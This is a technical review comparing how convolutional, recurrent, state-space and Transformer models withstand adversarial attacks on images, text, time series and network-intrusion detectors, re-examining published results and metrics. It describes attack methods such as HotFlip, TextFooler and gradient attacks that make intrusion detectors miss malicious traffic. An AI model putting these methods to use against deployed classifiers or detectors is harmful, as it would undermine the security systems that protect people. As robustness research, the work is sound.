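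On handwritten digits, models trained with PGD resisted little besides that attack. After PGD training, S4 classified 99.9% of images correctly under ten steps of PGD, but only 53.3% of clean images and 0.3% of images under AutoAttack. After TRADES training, it classified 89.0% correctly under AutoAttack.

The state-space models' CIFAR-10 scores are lower than the 45.4% that Liu and colleagues measured for an adversarially trained ResNet at nearly the same budget. Recurrence is only one of several possible reasons for the gap, because the state-space models were also small and processed each image pixel by pixel, while the ResNet had 23.5 million weights and processed the image in two dimensions.

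## On text, do recurrent models lose more than Transformers?

When an attacker may change only one word, recurrent networks make more errors than BERT, a Transformer, but most of the evidence comes from attacks that do not use gradients. BERT's lead shrinks when the attacker may change more words, and after adversarial training BERT can lose the most. The gradient-based comparisons mainly cover convolutional and recurrent networks, and their ranking changes with the dataset.

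### Why words resist gradients

Words, unlike pixel values, can't be changed by small amounts. A text network therefore uses a lookup table to replace each word with a vector, called its embedding. The gradient shows how to change that vector, but almost every point near it corresponds to no word. The film-review network of Papernot and colleagues, for example, has 10,000 words in a 128-dimensional space. For this reason, Fursov, Zaytsev and colleagues (2021) call partial derivatives with respect to the words themselves useless in *A Differentiable Language Model Adversarial Attack on Text Classifiers*.

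One way around the problem is to perturb the embeddings as if they were pixels. No text produces the resulting vectors, so the attacker must either feed them straight into the network or replace each one with the word with the nearest embedding. That word is usually the original one if the change was small, but may be unrelated if the change was large.

Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2020) attacked classifiers of Yelp reviews in *Elephant in the Room*. A version of FGSM applied to embeddings lowered the accuracy of a bidirectional LSTM (one that reads the text in both directions) with an attention layer from 96.8% to 88.7%. The successful adversarial examples scored only 15.4 out of 100 on BLEU, which measures word overlap with the original, and such attacks tended to produce incoherent text. An attack that swapped whole words lowered accuracy more, to 80.3%, and its examples scored 85.6 on BLEU.

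That attack was HotFlip, by Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017). It considers only real characters or words and uses the gradient to estimate which swap would raise the loss most. For a swap from word a to word b,

estimated rise in loss = (e_b − e_a) · ∇L

where e_a and e_b are the two embeddings and ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding at that position. One forward and one backward pass give the estimate for every swap at every position. For a 71-word review and a dictionary of 10,000 words, that is about 710,000 swaps, each of which would otherwise need its own forward pass.

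Suppose a classifier correctly labels "a good film" as positive. Its embeddings have two dimensions, with "good" at (0.5, 0.2), and the gradient at that point is (−2, 1).

| Candidate | Embedding | Difference from "good" | Estimated rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| great | (0.8, 0.1) | (0.3, −0.1) | −0.7 |
| solid | (0.4, −0.2) | (−0.1, −0.4) | −0.2 |
| decent | (0.3, 0.3) | (−0.2, 0.1) | 0.5 |
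| awful | (−0.9, 0.9) | (−1.4, 0.7) | 3.5 |

An unrestricted attacker would choose "awful", but that would make the review negative, so the classifier would be right to change its answer. An attacker limited to synonyms would choose "decent". FGSM with a budget of 0.05 would move the vector to (0.45, 0.25), but the nearest word in the table would still be "good", so rounding would undo the attack. The estimate also relies on the loss changing in a straight line between two words, which is least reliable for distant words such as "awful".

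Papernot and colleagues had used a cruder rule a year earlier. They chose the word whose difference from the original best matched the gradient in sign, ignoring size. In the example, "decent" and "awful" both match perfectly, so the rule can't choose between them. Changing about 9 of 71 words per review was enough to make their LSTM misclassify all 2,000 reviews. But these were the training reviews, on which the LSTM was 100% accurate before the attack, compared with 78% on test reviews. The attack also had no rule to preserve meaning, and in one negative review it replaced the opening "I" with "Excellent".

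In text, the perturbation budget is usually the number or share of words that the attacker may change, and the rules for acceptable replacements matter just as much. HotFlip, an attack by Ebrahimi and colleagues, changed characters in news articles and succeeded on 98% of the texts against a network that combines convolution with an LSTM. Against a convolutional network that reads whole words, the attack was allowed only one or two swaps between words with similar embeddings and the same part of speech. It found adversarial examples for only 2% of the correctly classified sentences. The networks, tasks and rules all differ between these two results, and a comparison of architectures has to hold the rules constant.

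### Gradient-based swaps on convolutional and recurrent networks

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Training with Fast Gradient Projection Method*, held them constant for a convolutional network and two LSTMs. Their attack, FGPM, uses the same estimate as HotFlip but considers only synonyms. It makes the substitution with the highest estimated rise in loss, recomputes the gradient, and repeats this until the class changes. It can replace up to a quarter of the words. The table gives accuracy before and after the attack on 200 texts from each dataset, with the drop in points in brackets.

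| Dataset | CNN | LSTM, three layers | Bidirectional LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (4 news topics) | 87.5% to 37.5% (50.0) | 90.5% to 31.0% (59.5) | 88.5% to 32.0% (56.5) |
| DBPedia (14 types of entry) | 99.5% to 40.0% (59.5) | 99.0% to 45.5% (53.5) | 99.0% to 47.5% (51.5) |
| Yahoo! Answers (10 topics) | 71.5% to 6.0% (65.5) | 72.5% to 17.0% (55.5) | 73.5% to 10.5% (63.0) |

The convolutional network loses the least on AG News and the most on the other two datasets. An accuracy near 40% on 200 texts has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so some of these gaps may be due to chance. The 11-point gap between the convolutional network and the LSTM on Yahoo! Answers is too large to dismiss as chance.

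Adversarial training removed most of the differences between the convolutional and recurrent models. Wang and colleagues trained with FGPM examples and a penalty for giving different logits to the clean and the attacked text. On AG News, accuracy under FGPM rose to 88.0% for the convolutional network and the LSTM, and to 87.5% for the bidirectional LSTM. On DBPedia, all three were between 98.0% and 99.0%, but a gap of up to five points remained on Yahoo! Answers. TRADES, which has produced some of the most robust image models, barely improved accuracy. Under FGPM on AG News, the convolutional network reached 40.0% and the LSTM 32.5%.

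Xu and colleagues concluded that convolutional networks are generally more vulnerable than recurrent ones. With a single HotFlip swap per review, accuracy fell from 94.3% to 81.5% for their convolutional network, but only from 96.6% to 93.2% for a bidirectional LSTM and from 96.8% to 92.5% for the version with attention. The LSTMs lost more accuracy under TextFooler, an attack that doesn't use gradients. The convolutional network's accuracy never fell much below 87%, even with seven swaps, while the two LSTMs dropped to 70.8% and 73.6%. BERT was tested only on adversarial examples made for the other networks, so the experiment gives no white-box result for a Transformer.

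In *Model Robustness with Text Classification*, Singh, Joshi and colleagues (2020) come closer to a gradient-based comparison of all three families. They used gradients from a convolutional network to find word replacements that changed its classification of Amazon reviews, such as "fantastic" for "good" before a noun. They then generalized these replacements into rules and applied the rules to an LSTM and to DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT.

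| Words changed | CNN | LSTM | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.1% | 89.1% | 93.0% |
| 1 | 87.4% | 86.1% | 92.0% |
| 2 | 85.9% | 85.2% | 90.4% |
| 3 | 85.7% | 84.9% | 88.4% |

With one replacement, DistilBERT loses 1.0 point and the LSTM loses 3.0. With three, DistilBERT loses 4.6 points and the LSTM 4.2, so the Transformer no longer loses less. However, this was a transfer attack, which chose the replacements using another model's gradients. An attack using each model's own gradients could have found different and more harmful replacements.

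### One-word attacks on LSTMs and BERT

The best-known direct comparison of recurrence and attention on text is *On the Robustness of Self-Attentive Models* by Hsieh, Cheng and colleagues (2019). They compared pretrained BERT with a bidirectional LSTM that has an attention layer. To separate the effect of pretraining, they also trained a smaller BERT with three self-attention layers from scratch.

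Each attack could replace one word. The strongest, a greedy search, blanked out each word in turn to find the one that most affected the predicted probability. It then tried other words from the vocabulary in that position until the prediction became wrong. The search needs only the model's outputs, not its gradients. A second version of the search preferred replacements that changed the embedding of the whole sentence as little as possible. Other attacks used a list of synonyms, or chose the word with the highest or lowest attention weight.

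Hsieh and colleagues measured attack success on 100 texts that all the compared models had classified correctly. The first three columns show results for sentiment in Yelp reviews, and the last two for MultiNLI, a dataset in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

| Attack | LSTM, Yelp | BERT, Yelp | Small BERT without pretraining, Yelp | LSTM, MultiNLI | BERT, MultiNLI |
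|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random word | 1.1% | 0.8% | 1% | 17.8% | 9.2% |
| Synonym list | 27% | 6% | 15% | 63% | 56% |
| Best attention-based attack | 62% | 17% | 35% | 78% | 54% |
| Greedy search | 79% | 52% | 53% | 95% | 75% |
| Greedy search, similar sentence | 78% | 50% | 53% | 95% | 75% |

With 100 texts, a success rate of 50% has a standard error of five points, so chance is unlikely to explain the gaps of 20 to 27 points under greedy search. The seven-point gap under the synonym attack on MultiNLI is much weaker evidence.

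Clean accuracy on Yelp was 93.7% for BERT, 90.7% for the LSTM and 87.3% for the small BERT. The small BERT made more errors than the LSTM on clean reviews but resisted greedy search better, and pretraining made almost no difference to that result. Pretraining may have mattered more under the other attacks, which succeeded about twice as often against the small BERT as against the full one, but the difference in size between the two models could also explain that gap. On MultiNLI, clean accuracy was 83.5% for BERT and 76% for the LSTM, and the small BERT did not reach a satisfactory accuracy.

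The LSTM's attention layer may account for part of its weakness. In one of the paper's examples, the layer gives "enjoyed" 53% of the total weight in a six-word sentence, so replacing that word changes most of what reaches the classifier. Attacks that replaced the most heavily weighted word succeeded on 62% of reviews against the LSTM but only 17% against BERT. Hsieh and colleagues instead attribute the gap to a changed word altering every later state of a recurrent network but, under their assumptions, only a few attention scores.

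Human ratings raise a more serious doubt about the gap between the LSTM and BERT. Hsieh and colleagues asked people to judge the sentiment of adversarial examples from the second greedy search. The raters agreed with the original label on 68.8% of the examples for BERT but only 52.1% of those for the LSTM, which is close to guessing between two classes. Many of the attacks on the LSTM had apparently changed the review's meaning or made it unclear. If the raters saw only successful examples, then attacks that also preserved the label for human readers succeeded on roughly 41% of reviews against the LSTM (78% × 52.1%) and 34% against BERT (50% × 68.8%). Counting only those attacks would shrink the gap in success rates from 28 points to about 6.

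The Transformer was also more robust in translation. An attack designed to force a chosen word into the output succeeded on 27.5% of sentences against an LSTM and 10.5% against a Transformer. But Hsieh and colleagues trained the LSTM themselves and downloaded a pretrained Transformer, so the two may have had different training data.

### TextFooler, with no limit on the number of words

Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, tested convolutional, recurrent and Transformer models with one attack, TextFooler. It deletes each word in turn to measure how much the prediction depends on it. Starting with the most important word, it considers up to 50 synonyms for each, discards those with a different part of speech, and checks that the sentence keeps a similar meaning. It continues until the prediction changes or it has no words left to replace. Like greedy search, it needs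 no gradients.

The models were a convolutional network, a one-layer bidirectional LSTM with 150 hidden units, and a pretrained BERT with 110 million weights. The table gives accuracy before and after the attack on 1,000 texts, then the share of words the attack changed.

| Dataset | CNN | LSTM | BERT | Words changed: CNN, LSTM, BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews (MR) | 78.0% to 2.8% | 80.7% to 3.1% | 86.0% to 11.5% | 14.3%, 14.9%, 16.7% |
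| Long film reviews (IMDB) | 89.2% to 0.0% | 89.8% to 0.3% | 90.9% to 13.6% | 3.5%, 5.1%, 6.1% |
| Yelp reviews | 93.8% to 1.1% | 96.0% to 2.1% | 97.0% to 6.6% | 8.3%, 10.6%, 13.9% |
| AG News | 91.5% to 1.5% | 91.3% to 3.8% | 94.2% to 12.5% | 15.2%, 18.6%, 22.0% |
| Fake news | 96.7% to 15.9% | 94.0% to 16.4% | 97.8% to 19.3% | 11.0%, 10.1%, 11.7% |

BERT is the most accurate model under attack on all five datasets. It also loses the least accuracy on four of them, between 3 and 12 points less than the LSTM. On fake news, the LSTM loses slightly less than BERT (77.6 points against 78.5). The LSTM and the convolutional network are within 2.3 points of each other under attack on all five datasets.

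TextFooler keeps changing words until it succeeds or has none left to try, so most of these accuracies are near zero and are a poor measure of how hard each model was to attack. The share of words it had to change is a better measure. That share is highest for BERT on every dataset, and higher for the LSTM than for the convolutional network on four of the five. By this measure, the recurrent model is less robust than the pretrained Transformer, although BERT's size and pretraining could explain the difference.

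BERT had no such advantage on sentence pairs. On SNLI, another dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, its accuracy fell from 89.4% to 4.0%, while ESIM, a model built on LSTMs, fell from 86.5% to 5.1%. On the main version of MultiNLI, BERT lost more points than ESIM (75.5 against 69.9), but it started higher and stayed slightly more accurate (9.6% against 7.7%). BERT's 20-point lead on MultiNLI under one-word attacks almost disappeared when the attacker could change more words.

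Adversarial training can reverse which models lose more accuracy. *Less is More* (2023) compares a convolutional network, an LSTM and BERT under TextFooler and two other word-swapping attacks, using the same set of allowed synonyms throughout. After one form of adversarial training, average accuracy under the three attacks on one dataset was 69.9% for the convolutional network, 67.9% for the LSTM and 65.6% for BERT. BERT had the highest clean accuracy (93.2%, against about 87% for the others), so it lost by far the most, 27.6 points against 17.4 for the convolutional network and 19.1 for the LSTM. On a second dataset BERT again lost the most, but by only 2 to 4 points.

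### Recent results, including a state-space model

Recent work adds newer models, but often tests each one with a different attack. Bouri and Saoud (2025), in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, tested a convolutional network, a bidirectional LSTM, BERT and the state-space model S4 on IMDB film reviews. Besides TextFooler, they used PWWS, which replaces influential words with dictionary synonyms, and a particle swarm search, which improves a group of candidate texts at once. None of these attacks uses gradients. The table gives accuracy under attack for the combinations of model and attack for which they reported numbers.

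| Model | Training | PWWS | Particle swarm | TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | Ordinary | 0.6% | 1.4% | |
| Bidirectional LSTM | Ordinary | 0.2% | 0.3% | |
| BERT | Ordinary | | | 10.3% |
| CNN | With defence | 76.3% | 84.3% | |
| Bidirectional LSTM | With defence | 76.8% | 84.3% | |
| S4 | With defence | 49.4% | 42.6% | 52.6% |
| BERT-based | With defence | | | 90.6% |

BERT's 10.3% and the LSTM's 0.2% are not directly comparable because the two models were tested against different attacks. Jin and colleagues ran TextFooler on both, so their results are better evidence for BERT's lead on IMDB. The convolutional network and the LSTM were tested against the same attacks, and their results were almost identical, with or without the defence.

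S4 did far worse than either of them with the defence. Its clean accuracy after ordinary training was 88.1%, about the same as theirs, so a weaker starting point does not explain the gap. The defence may explain some of it, because it had the least effect on S4. Bouri and Saoud calculate an upper limit on how strongly each output of a layer can respond to each input, and add the sum of these limits to the training loss. This penalty reduced the sum by 62% for the convolutional network, 53% for the LSTM and 43% for S4. S4's low accuracy is therefore weak evidence that state-space models are inherently easier to attack. The defended BERT's 90.6% is also hard to interpret, because it may come from a mixed model. Bouri and Saoud derived the limits for convolutional, LSTM and S4 layers but not for self-attention, and they describe using BERT to supply embeddings to a convolutional network or an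 LSTM.

Chiuseni, Bahizire and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness in Smishing Detection*, report F1, which the other comparisons leave out. They trained detectors for fraudulent text messages in English and Swahili. One combined convolution with a bidirectional LSTM and had a clean F1 of 89.7%. Two were multilingual Transformers, mBERT (94.3%) and XLM-RoBERTa (95.7%). The attacks replaced characters with lookalikes or misspellings, changed spaces and punctuation, or translated key phrases into the other language. The table gives the relative drop in F1.

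| Attack | Strength | CNN-BiLSTM | mBERT | XLM-RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed characters | Medium | 2.5% | 5.4% | 4.0% |
| Changed characters | High | 48.7% | 15.2% | 23.3% |
| Changed spacing | Medium | 17.0% | 18.6% | 9.6% |
| Changed spacing | High | 72.2% | 32.2% | 35.1% |
| Switched language | Medium | 10.2% | 2.0% | 4.0% |
| Switched language | High | 26.8% | 2.7% | 4.8% |

At high attack strength, the CNN-BiLSTM loses by far the most under all three attacks. At medium strength, mBERT loses slightly more than the CNN-BiLSTM under two of the three. The test set has only about 71 fraudulent messages, so differences of a few points are unreliable, but the gaps at high strength are large enough to be reliable.

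The attacks differed between models, though. For the CNN-BiLSTM, a language model rewrote messages without knowledge of the detector. For the Transformers, it changed only the three, six or ten tokens with the highest attention weights. Chiuseni and colleagues designed this second attack because the general one had reduced the Transformers' F1 by less than 3% in preliminary tests. Using the general attack on all three models would therefore have favoured the Transformers even more. The Transformers may have lost less for reasons other than attention. The CNN-BiLSTM reads whole words, so one changed character can turn a familiar word into an unknown one, while the Transformers split the word into smaller pieces and may still recognise some of them. Their multilingual pretraining also prepares them for a switch of language.

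Results also vary among Transformers. *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models* (Gidatkar, Ajao and Shardlow, 2025) reports that TextFooler lowered BERT's accuracy from 48% to 3%, while no attack succeeded against RoBERTa or Flan-T5. BERT's 48% accuracy before the attack is far below what it reached in the tests by Jin and colleagues, which suggests a problem with the model or the set-up.

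### Which results use gradients, and which report F1

None of these studies reports F1 for a convolutional, a recurrent and a Transformer model under the same gradient-based attack.

| Study | Families | Gradients | Same attack for all | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Convolutional, recurrent | Yes, each model's own | Yes | Accuracy |
| Xu and colleagues, HotFlip | Convolutional, recurrent; BERT by transfer | Yes, except for BERT | No | Accuracy |
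| Singh and colleagues | All three | Only those of the convolutional network | Same rules | Accuracy |
| Hsieh and colleagues | Recurrent, Transformer | No | Yes | Success rate |
| Jin and colleagues | All three | No | Yes | Accuracy |
| *Less is More* | All three | No | Yes | Accuracy |
| Bouri and Saoud | All three, and S4 | No | No | Accuracy |
| Chiuseni and colleagues | Convolutional-recurrent mix, Transformer | No | No | F1 |

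No technical obstacle explains this. All three families start from embeddings, where a gradient can be computed, so the HotFlip estimate works on each of them. Comparing the results would require the same list of synonyms and the same limit on changed words for every model.

Accuracy can be a poor substitute for F1 on text because some attacks work much better on one class than on the other. Jin and colleagues found it much easier to make a model label real news as fake than the reverse. Suppose the two classes are equally large and an attack leaves a model with 16.4% accuracy, as TextFooler did to the LSTM. If the model is right only on fake articles, F1 is 28% for fake news and zero for real news. If the errors are split evenly between the classes, F1 is 16.4% for both.

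## On time series and network traffic, which family keeps the highest F1?

No family consistently keeps the highest F1. The clearest lead belongs to a network called a "CNN" that contains no convolution, and most of that lead disappears at larger perturbation budgets. Other comparisons mix F1 with a second measure or leave out at least one of the three families.

### All three families under the same attacks

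Sokerin, Anikin and colleagues (2025), in *Concealed Adversarial attacks on neural networks for sequential data*, attacked four time-series classifiers: the convolutional network ResCNN, a recurrent network with an attention layer, the state-space model S4, and PatchTST, a Transformer whose tokens are short segments of the series. They trained each model on six datasets from the UCR archive, a standard collection of labelled time series. Before the attacks, F1 was above 75% in every case and above 90% in almost all. Iterative FGSM reduced it to an average of 13.9%.

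That average covers all four models together. For individual models, Sokerin and colleagues publish a score that they call successfulness:

S = 2CE / (C + E)

E is one minus the classifier's F1 under attack. C is one minus the F1 of a detector, a second network meant to distinguish attacked series from clean ones. An attack that greatly lowers the classifier's F1 but is easy to detect therefore gets a low score. Plain iterative FGSM is such an attack, with an average E of 0.861 and an average C of 0.239.

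Their own attack tries to fool the classifier and the detector together. At each step it raises

L(f(x), y) − α · log D(x)

where f is the classifier, D(x) is the detector's estimated probability that x is an attacked series, and α sets the weight of the second term. This "sum" version has a somewhat lower average E (0.744) but a far higher average C (0.878). Another version uses the harmonic mean of the two terms. The table gives each model's average successfulness over the six datasets. Higher scores are worse for the model.

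| Attack | ResCNN | Recurrent with attention | PatchTST | S4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative FGSM | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.33 |
| PGD | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.34 |
| Iterative FGSM, sum | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| Iterative FGSM, harmonic | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| PGD, sum | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.62 |

PatchTST has the best score under the two plain attacks and the worst under the first concealed one. These scores are not enough to rank the families by F1, because each detector had the same architecture as the classifier it protected. The recurrent network's fairly low scores under the concealed attacks could mean that its F1 fell little, or that the recurrent detector detected attacks well.

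The scores set an upper limit on F1. Since C cannot exceed 1, E is at least S / (2 − S), so F1 is at most 2(1 − S) / (2 − S). Under the most successful attack on each of the six datasets, ResCNN's F1 was at most 25%. On the dataset where each of the other models was least affected, the limit was 49% for PatchTST, 57% for S4 and 65% for the recurrent network, but their true F1 may have been much lower. On the Coffee dataset, all four models have a score of 1.0 under both concealed versions of iterative FGSM, so F1 was zero for every family.

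The models may also have faced different perturbation budgets. Sokerin and colleagues chose a step size between 0.005 and 0.05 separately for each model and dataset, and their iterative FGSM had no projection to limit the total change. Over forty steps, the change can reach 0.2 at the smallest step size and 2.0 at the largest.

### Accuracy and F1 on 1.2 million network flows

Raj and colleagues report accuracy, precision, recall and F1 at fixed budgets for a "CNN", an LSTM and a random forest, but not for a Transformer. Their data are 1.23 million network flows from smart devices. Each flow summarises one exchange between two machines in 30 numbers, such as its duration and packet counts. The models sort flows into benign traffic and 11 types of attack. The table gives results on 246,283 test flows, using weighted F1.

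| Attack | Budget | "CNN": accuracy | Precision | F1 | LSTM: accuracy | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 99.1% | 99.3% | 99.2% | 99.4% | 99.5% | 99.4% |
| FGSM | 0.01 | 95.5% | 96.9% | 96.0% | 85.0% | 92.2% | 87.2% |
| FGSM | 0.05 | 56.1% | 66.2% | 59.3% | 58.3% | 72.6% | 56.9% |
| FGSM | 0.1 | 49.5% | 58.6% | 48.7% | 51.3% | 57.1% | 48.1% |
| PGD | 0.01 | 85.4% | 95.6% | 88.7% | 68.6% | 88.7% | 73.1% |
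| PGD | 0.05 | 45.3% | 62.1% | 47.5% | 49.0% | 55.4% | 48.3% |
| PGD | 0.1 | 28.7% | 38.0% | 28.6% | 29.6% | 31.8% | 25.0% |

At the smallest budget, the "CNN" leads on F1 by 9 points under FGSM and 16 under PGD. At the two larger budgets, the LSTM has the higher accuracy in all four tests, but the "CNN" has the higher F1 in three of them. With so many test flows, the sampling error is only about 0.1 points, but each network was trained only once, and another run could change the smaller gaps. The table omits recall because weighted recall always equals accuracy.

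Weighted F1 gives little weight to the rarest classes, where both networks score lowest. Without an attack, both have an F1 above 96% on ten of the twelve classes. On UDP floods, a rare kind of denial-of-service attack, F1 is 34.3% for the "CNN" and 51.8% for the LSTM. On ARP spoofing, in which an attacker impersonates another device on the local network, F1 is 4.1% for the "CNN" and 9.5% for the LSTM. The test set contains only one ARP spoofing flow, so these scores mean that both networks detected it but also raised false alarms, 47 for the "CNN" and 19 for the LSTM. Macro F1 comes to 85.7% for the "CNN" and 87.9% for the LSTM, more than 11 points below weighted F1.

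Raj and colleagues found that the drop in F1 differed greatly between traffic categories. Under FGSM at 0.1, F1 on benign traffic fell from almost 99% to about 20% for both networks. F1 fell moderately on scans and denial-of-service attacks, and hardly at all on attempts to guess passwords.

### What the "CNN" and the LSTM compute

Raj and colleagues describe their "CNN" as a fully connected network with convolutional-style regularisation, which confirms that it has no sliding filters. Each of its six hidden layers computes

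h′ = Dropout(ReLU(BN(Wh + b)))

where W and b are the layer's weights. BN is batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's values, and dropout sets random units to zero during training. Unlike in a convolution, each feature has its own weights, so the order of the features makes no difference to what the network can learn.

The LSTM has no sequence to work through, because it reads all 30 features as a single time step. An LSTM normally starts with a memory cell and an output of zero. At the first step its update is therefore

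c₁ = f₁ ⊙ 0 + i₁ ⊙ z₁ = i₁ ⊙ z₁

The forget gate f₁ and the weights that would carry information from the previous step both multiply zero, so they have no effect. This leaves a feed-forward network with gates. The forget gate therefore cannot filter out adversarial changes as noise here, which Raj and colleagues had suggested it might do.

The experiment therefore compares two feed-forward networks. Besides the gates, they differ in dropout and learning rate, and only the "CNN" uses batch normalisation. Any of these differences could explain the gap at a budget of 0.01.

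Recurrent intrusion detectors that judge each flow partly by the flows before it have an additional weakness. *TEAM* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2024) found that an altered flow could make such a detector misclassify later malicious flows that the attacker had not changed. In the most extreme case, this raised the misclassification rate on those later flows by more than 95%. This cannot happen in an LSTM that reads one flow in one step.

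One of the robustness scores in the paper by Raj and colleagues also has a misleading name. CLEVER normally estimates the smallest change that would make a particular model misclassify an input. The formula in the paper instead takes 100 examples of a class and averages the L2 distances between them:

CLEVER = (1 / N(N − 1)) · Σ ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖₂

where N is 100 and the sum runs over all pairs of different examples. No model appears in it. Raj and colleagues report that scanning attacks have low scores across all architectures and take this as a universal vulnerability, but the formula can't distinguish one architecture from another. A low score means only that the examples lie close together, and a tight cluster can still be far from any class boundary. Their second measure, "perturbability", is nearly the same average over all test examples of a class, so it adds little independent evidence.

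Raj and colleagues recommend CNNs for intrusion detection in production, but their tests provide no evidence about convolution. At most, the results support choosing the fully connected network they tested over their single-step LSTM when the attacker's budget is about 0.01. They also recommend CNNs for recognising benign traffic, although the LSTM did better at this under PGD with a budget of 0.1.

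### Recurrent detectors under attacks that raise or hide alarms

Many detectors for vehicles and aircraft learn only from normal data. They predict the next message or reconstruct the current ones, and raise an alarm when the error exceeds a threshold. An attacker must lower this error to hide an intrusion or raise it to cause false alarms.

*Adversarial Attacks against Deep-Learning-Based Automatic Dependent Surveillance-Broadcast Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Models* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tests attacks that raise the error of four detectors. The detectors monitor the position, speed and heading that aircraft broadcast. Two of them predict the next values, one with an LSTM and one with a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a simpler relative of the LSTM. The other two are autoencoders, which compress their input and reconstruct it. One is an LSTM encoder-decoder and the other is a variational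 autoencoder (VAE) with recurrent layers. Of three attacks with a budget of 0.05, the strongest took 50 steps, averaged the gradient over 13 neighbouring points in time and accumulated it from step to step. The table shows each score before and after this attack.

| Detector | False alarms | Missed anomalies | F1, normal data | F1, anomalies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 9.1% to 94.5% | 10.7% to 2.7% | 90.2% to 10.3% | 90.0% to 66.7% |
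| GRU | 9.0% to 92.8% | 10.9% to 2.8% | 90.1% to 11.3% | 90.0% to 67.0% |
| LSTM encoder-decoder | 7.9% to 91.0% | 8.6% to 3.6% | 91.8% to 16.1% | 91.7% to 67.1% |
| VAE | 4.9% to 91.1% | 7.7% to 2.4% | 93.8% to 13.6% | 93.6% to 67.6% |

The false alarm rate rose above 90%, while the detectors missed fewer anomalies than before. Luo and colleagues treat normal data as the positive class, so their F1 falls to between 10% and 16%. The last column shows F1 with anomalies as the positive class, calculated from the two error rates and the fact that half of the test data are anomalies. This F1 is still about 67%, which a detector would score by raising an alarm on every message. The detectors are useless under either convention, but F1 drops by about 80 points when normal data are the positive class and by 23 to 26 points when anomalies are.

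The two autoencoders had higher F1 than the two predictors under weaker attacks. With FGSM, F1 on normal data was 74.8% for the LSTM encoder-decoder and 82.0% for the VAE, compared with 63.2% for the LSTM predictor and 64.2% for the GRU. With iterative FGSM, it fell to 47.3% and 54.5% for the autoencoders and about 26% for the predictors. All four detectors use recurrent layers, so these gaps come from other differences in their design.

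Longari, Cerracchio and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Resilience of Automotive Intrusion Detection Systems to Adversarial Manipulation*, attacked detectors in the other direction, making malicious packets pass as normal. The detectors monitor a car's internal network, which its control units use to exchange short packets. The attacker injects malicious packets and adjusts them step by step to lower the detector's error until it stops raising an alarm. Normal packets stay the same, so the number of false alarms doesn't change, and the paper reports mainly recall.

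The table shows their results for injected packets with random values, under the white-box attack that lowered each detector's recall most. The F1 scores are estimates from the published average precision and recall, with false alarms held constant. The last column gives the largest change to any field in a packet, as a share of that field's range, averaged over all malicious packets.

| Detector | Recall | Estimated F1 | Average largest change |
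|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected autoencoder | 92% to 43% | 80% to 47% | 0.18 |
| CANdito, an LSTM autoencoder | 98% to 89% | 87% to 82% | 0.01 |
| Short LSTM predictor | 89% to 29% | 60% to 25% | 0.79 |
| Long LSTM predictor | 84% to 24% | 57% to 20% | 0.76 |
| Short GRU predictor | 90% to 35% | 66% to 32% | 0.70 |
| Long GRU predictor | 91% to 31% | 62% to 27% | 0.76 |

CANdito keeps by far the highest F1. It contains two LSTM layers, as the short LSTM predictor does, so recurrence alone does not make a detector fragile. But the attacks had no common limit on how much they could change a packet. Against the predictors, the attacker changed the most affected field by at least 70% of its range on average, while it hardly changed the packets aimed at CANdito. Larger changes might not have helped the attacker, or the attack may have failed to find ones that would.

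CANdito also lost the least recall when the injected packets gradually moved one signal to a new value, dropping 12 points while the four predictors dropped 45 to 50. Results for a third type of intrusion, which moves a signal towards zero, are less reliable. In one test of this type, the short LSTM apparently detected packets that had changed by 0.00 on average more easily than the originals, with a recall of 67% instead of 53%. That difference must come mostly from something other than the attack.

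### Mixed networks and exchanged layers

*Towards an Awareness of Time Series Anomaly Detection Models' Adversarial Vulnerability* (Tariq, Le and Woo, 2022) reports FGSM and PGD attacks on older detectors for sensor data, with a budget of 0.1. The F1 of MSCRED, which combines convolution with recurrence, fell from 89.0% to 49.3% under FGSM and 49.2% under PGD. For MTAD-GAT, which applies attention to a graph of sensors and time points, PGD lowered F1 from 95.0% to 68.7% on data from a Mars rover, from 89.4% to 77.5% on satellite data and from 99.9% to 66.5% on server data.

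The two detectors' drops are not comparable, because MSCRED was tested on different, artificial data. MSCRED's F1 scores before and after the attack may also not be the same kind of average. Its clean precision of 100% and recall of 80% look like scores for the anomaly class alone. Under FGSM, its precision of 48.7%, recall of 50.0% and F1 of 49.3% fit a macro average for a detector that labels everything normal. Tariq and colleagues write that MSCRED classified everything as an anomaly, but with about 1% anomalies in the data, that would give a macro F1 of only about 1%.

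Galib and Bashyal (2023), in *On the Susceptibility and Robustness of Time Series Models*, tested seven convolutional, recurrent and mixed networks. Their only classification task was detecting from electrical brain signals whether a person's eyes were open. The paper reports accuracy rather than F1.

| Network | Clean | FGSM | Iterative FGSM | PGD | Largest drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
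| Plain recurrent | 75% | 65% | 73% | 66% | 10 |
| Convolutional | 77% | 66% | 74% | 65% | 12 |
| LSTM, several layers | 82% | 62% | 74% | 67% | 20 |
| GRU | 81% | 59% | 74% | 61% | 22 |
| CNN-LSTM | 76% | 54% | 69% | 59% | 22 |
| LSTM | 82% | 59% | 72% | 62% | 23 |
| ConvLSTM | 79% | 61% | 75% | 56% | 23 |

The plain recurrent network loses the least. Galib and Bashyal nevertheless conclude that GRUs and plain recurrent networks seem more vulnerable than the others, but they draw on all their experiments, including five forecasting tasks where F1 does not apply. The attack settings make both the table and the conclusion hard to trust. Perturbation budgets differed between models, ranging from 0.1 to 0.3. Single-step FGSM also reduced accuracy by 8 to 15 points more than iterative FGSM on every network, which suggests that the iterative attack was badly tuned.

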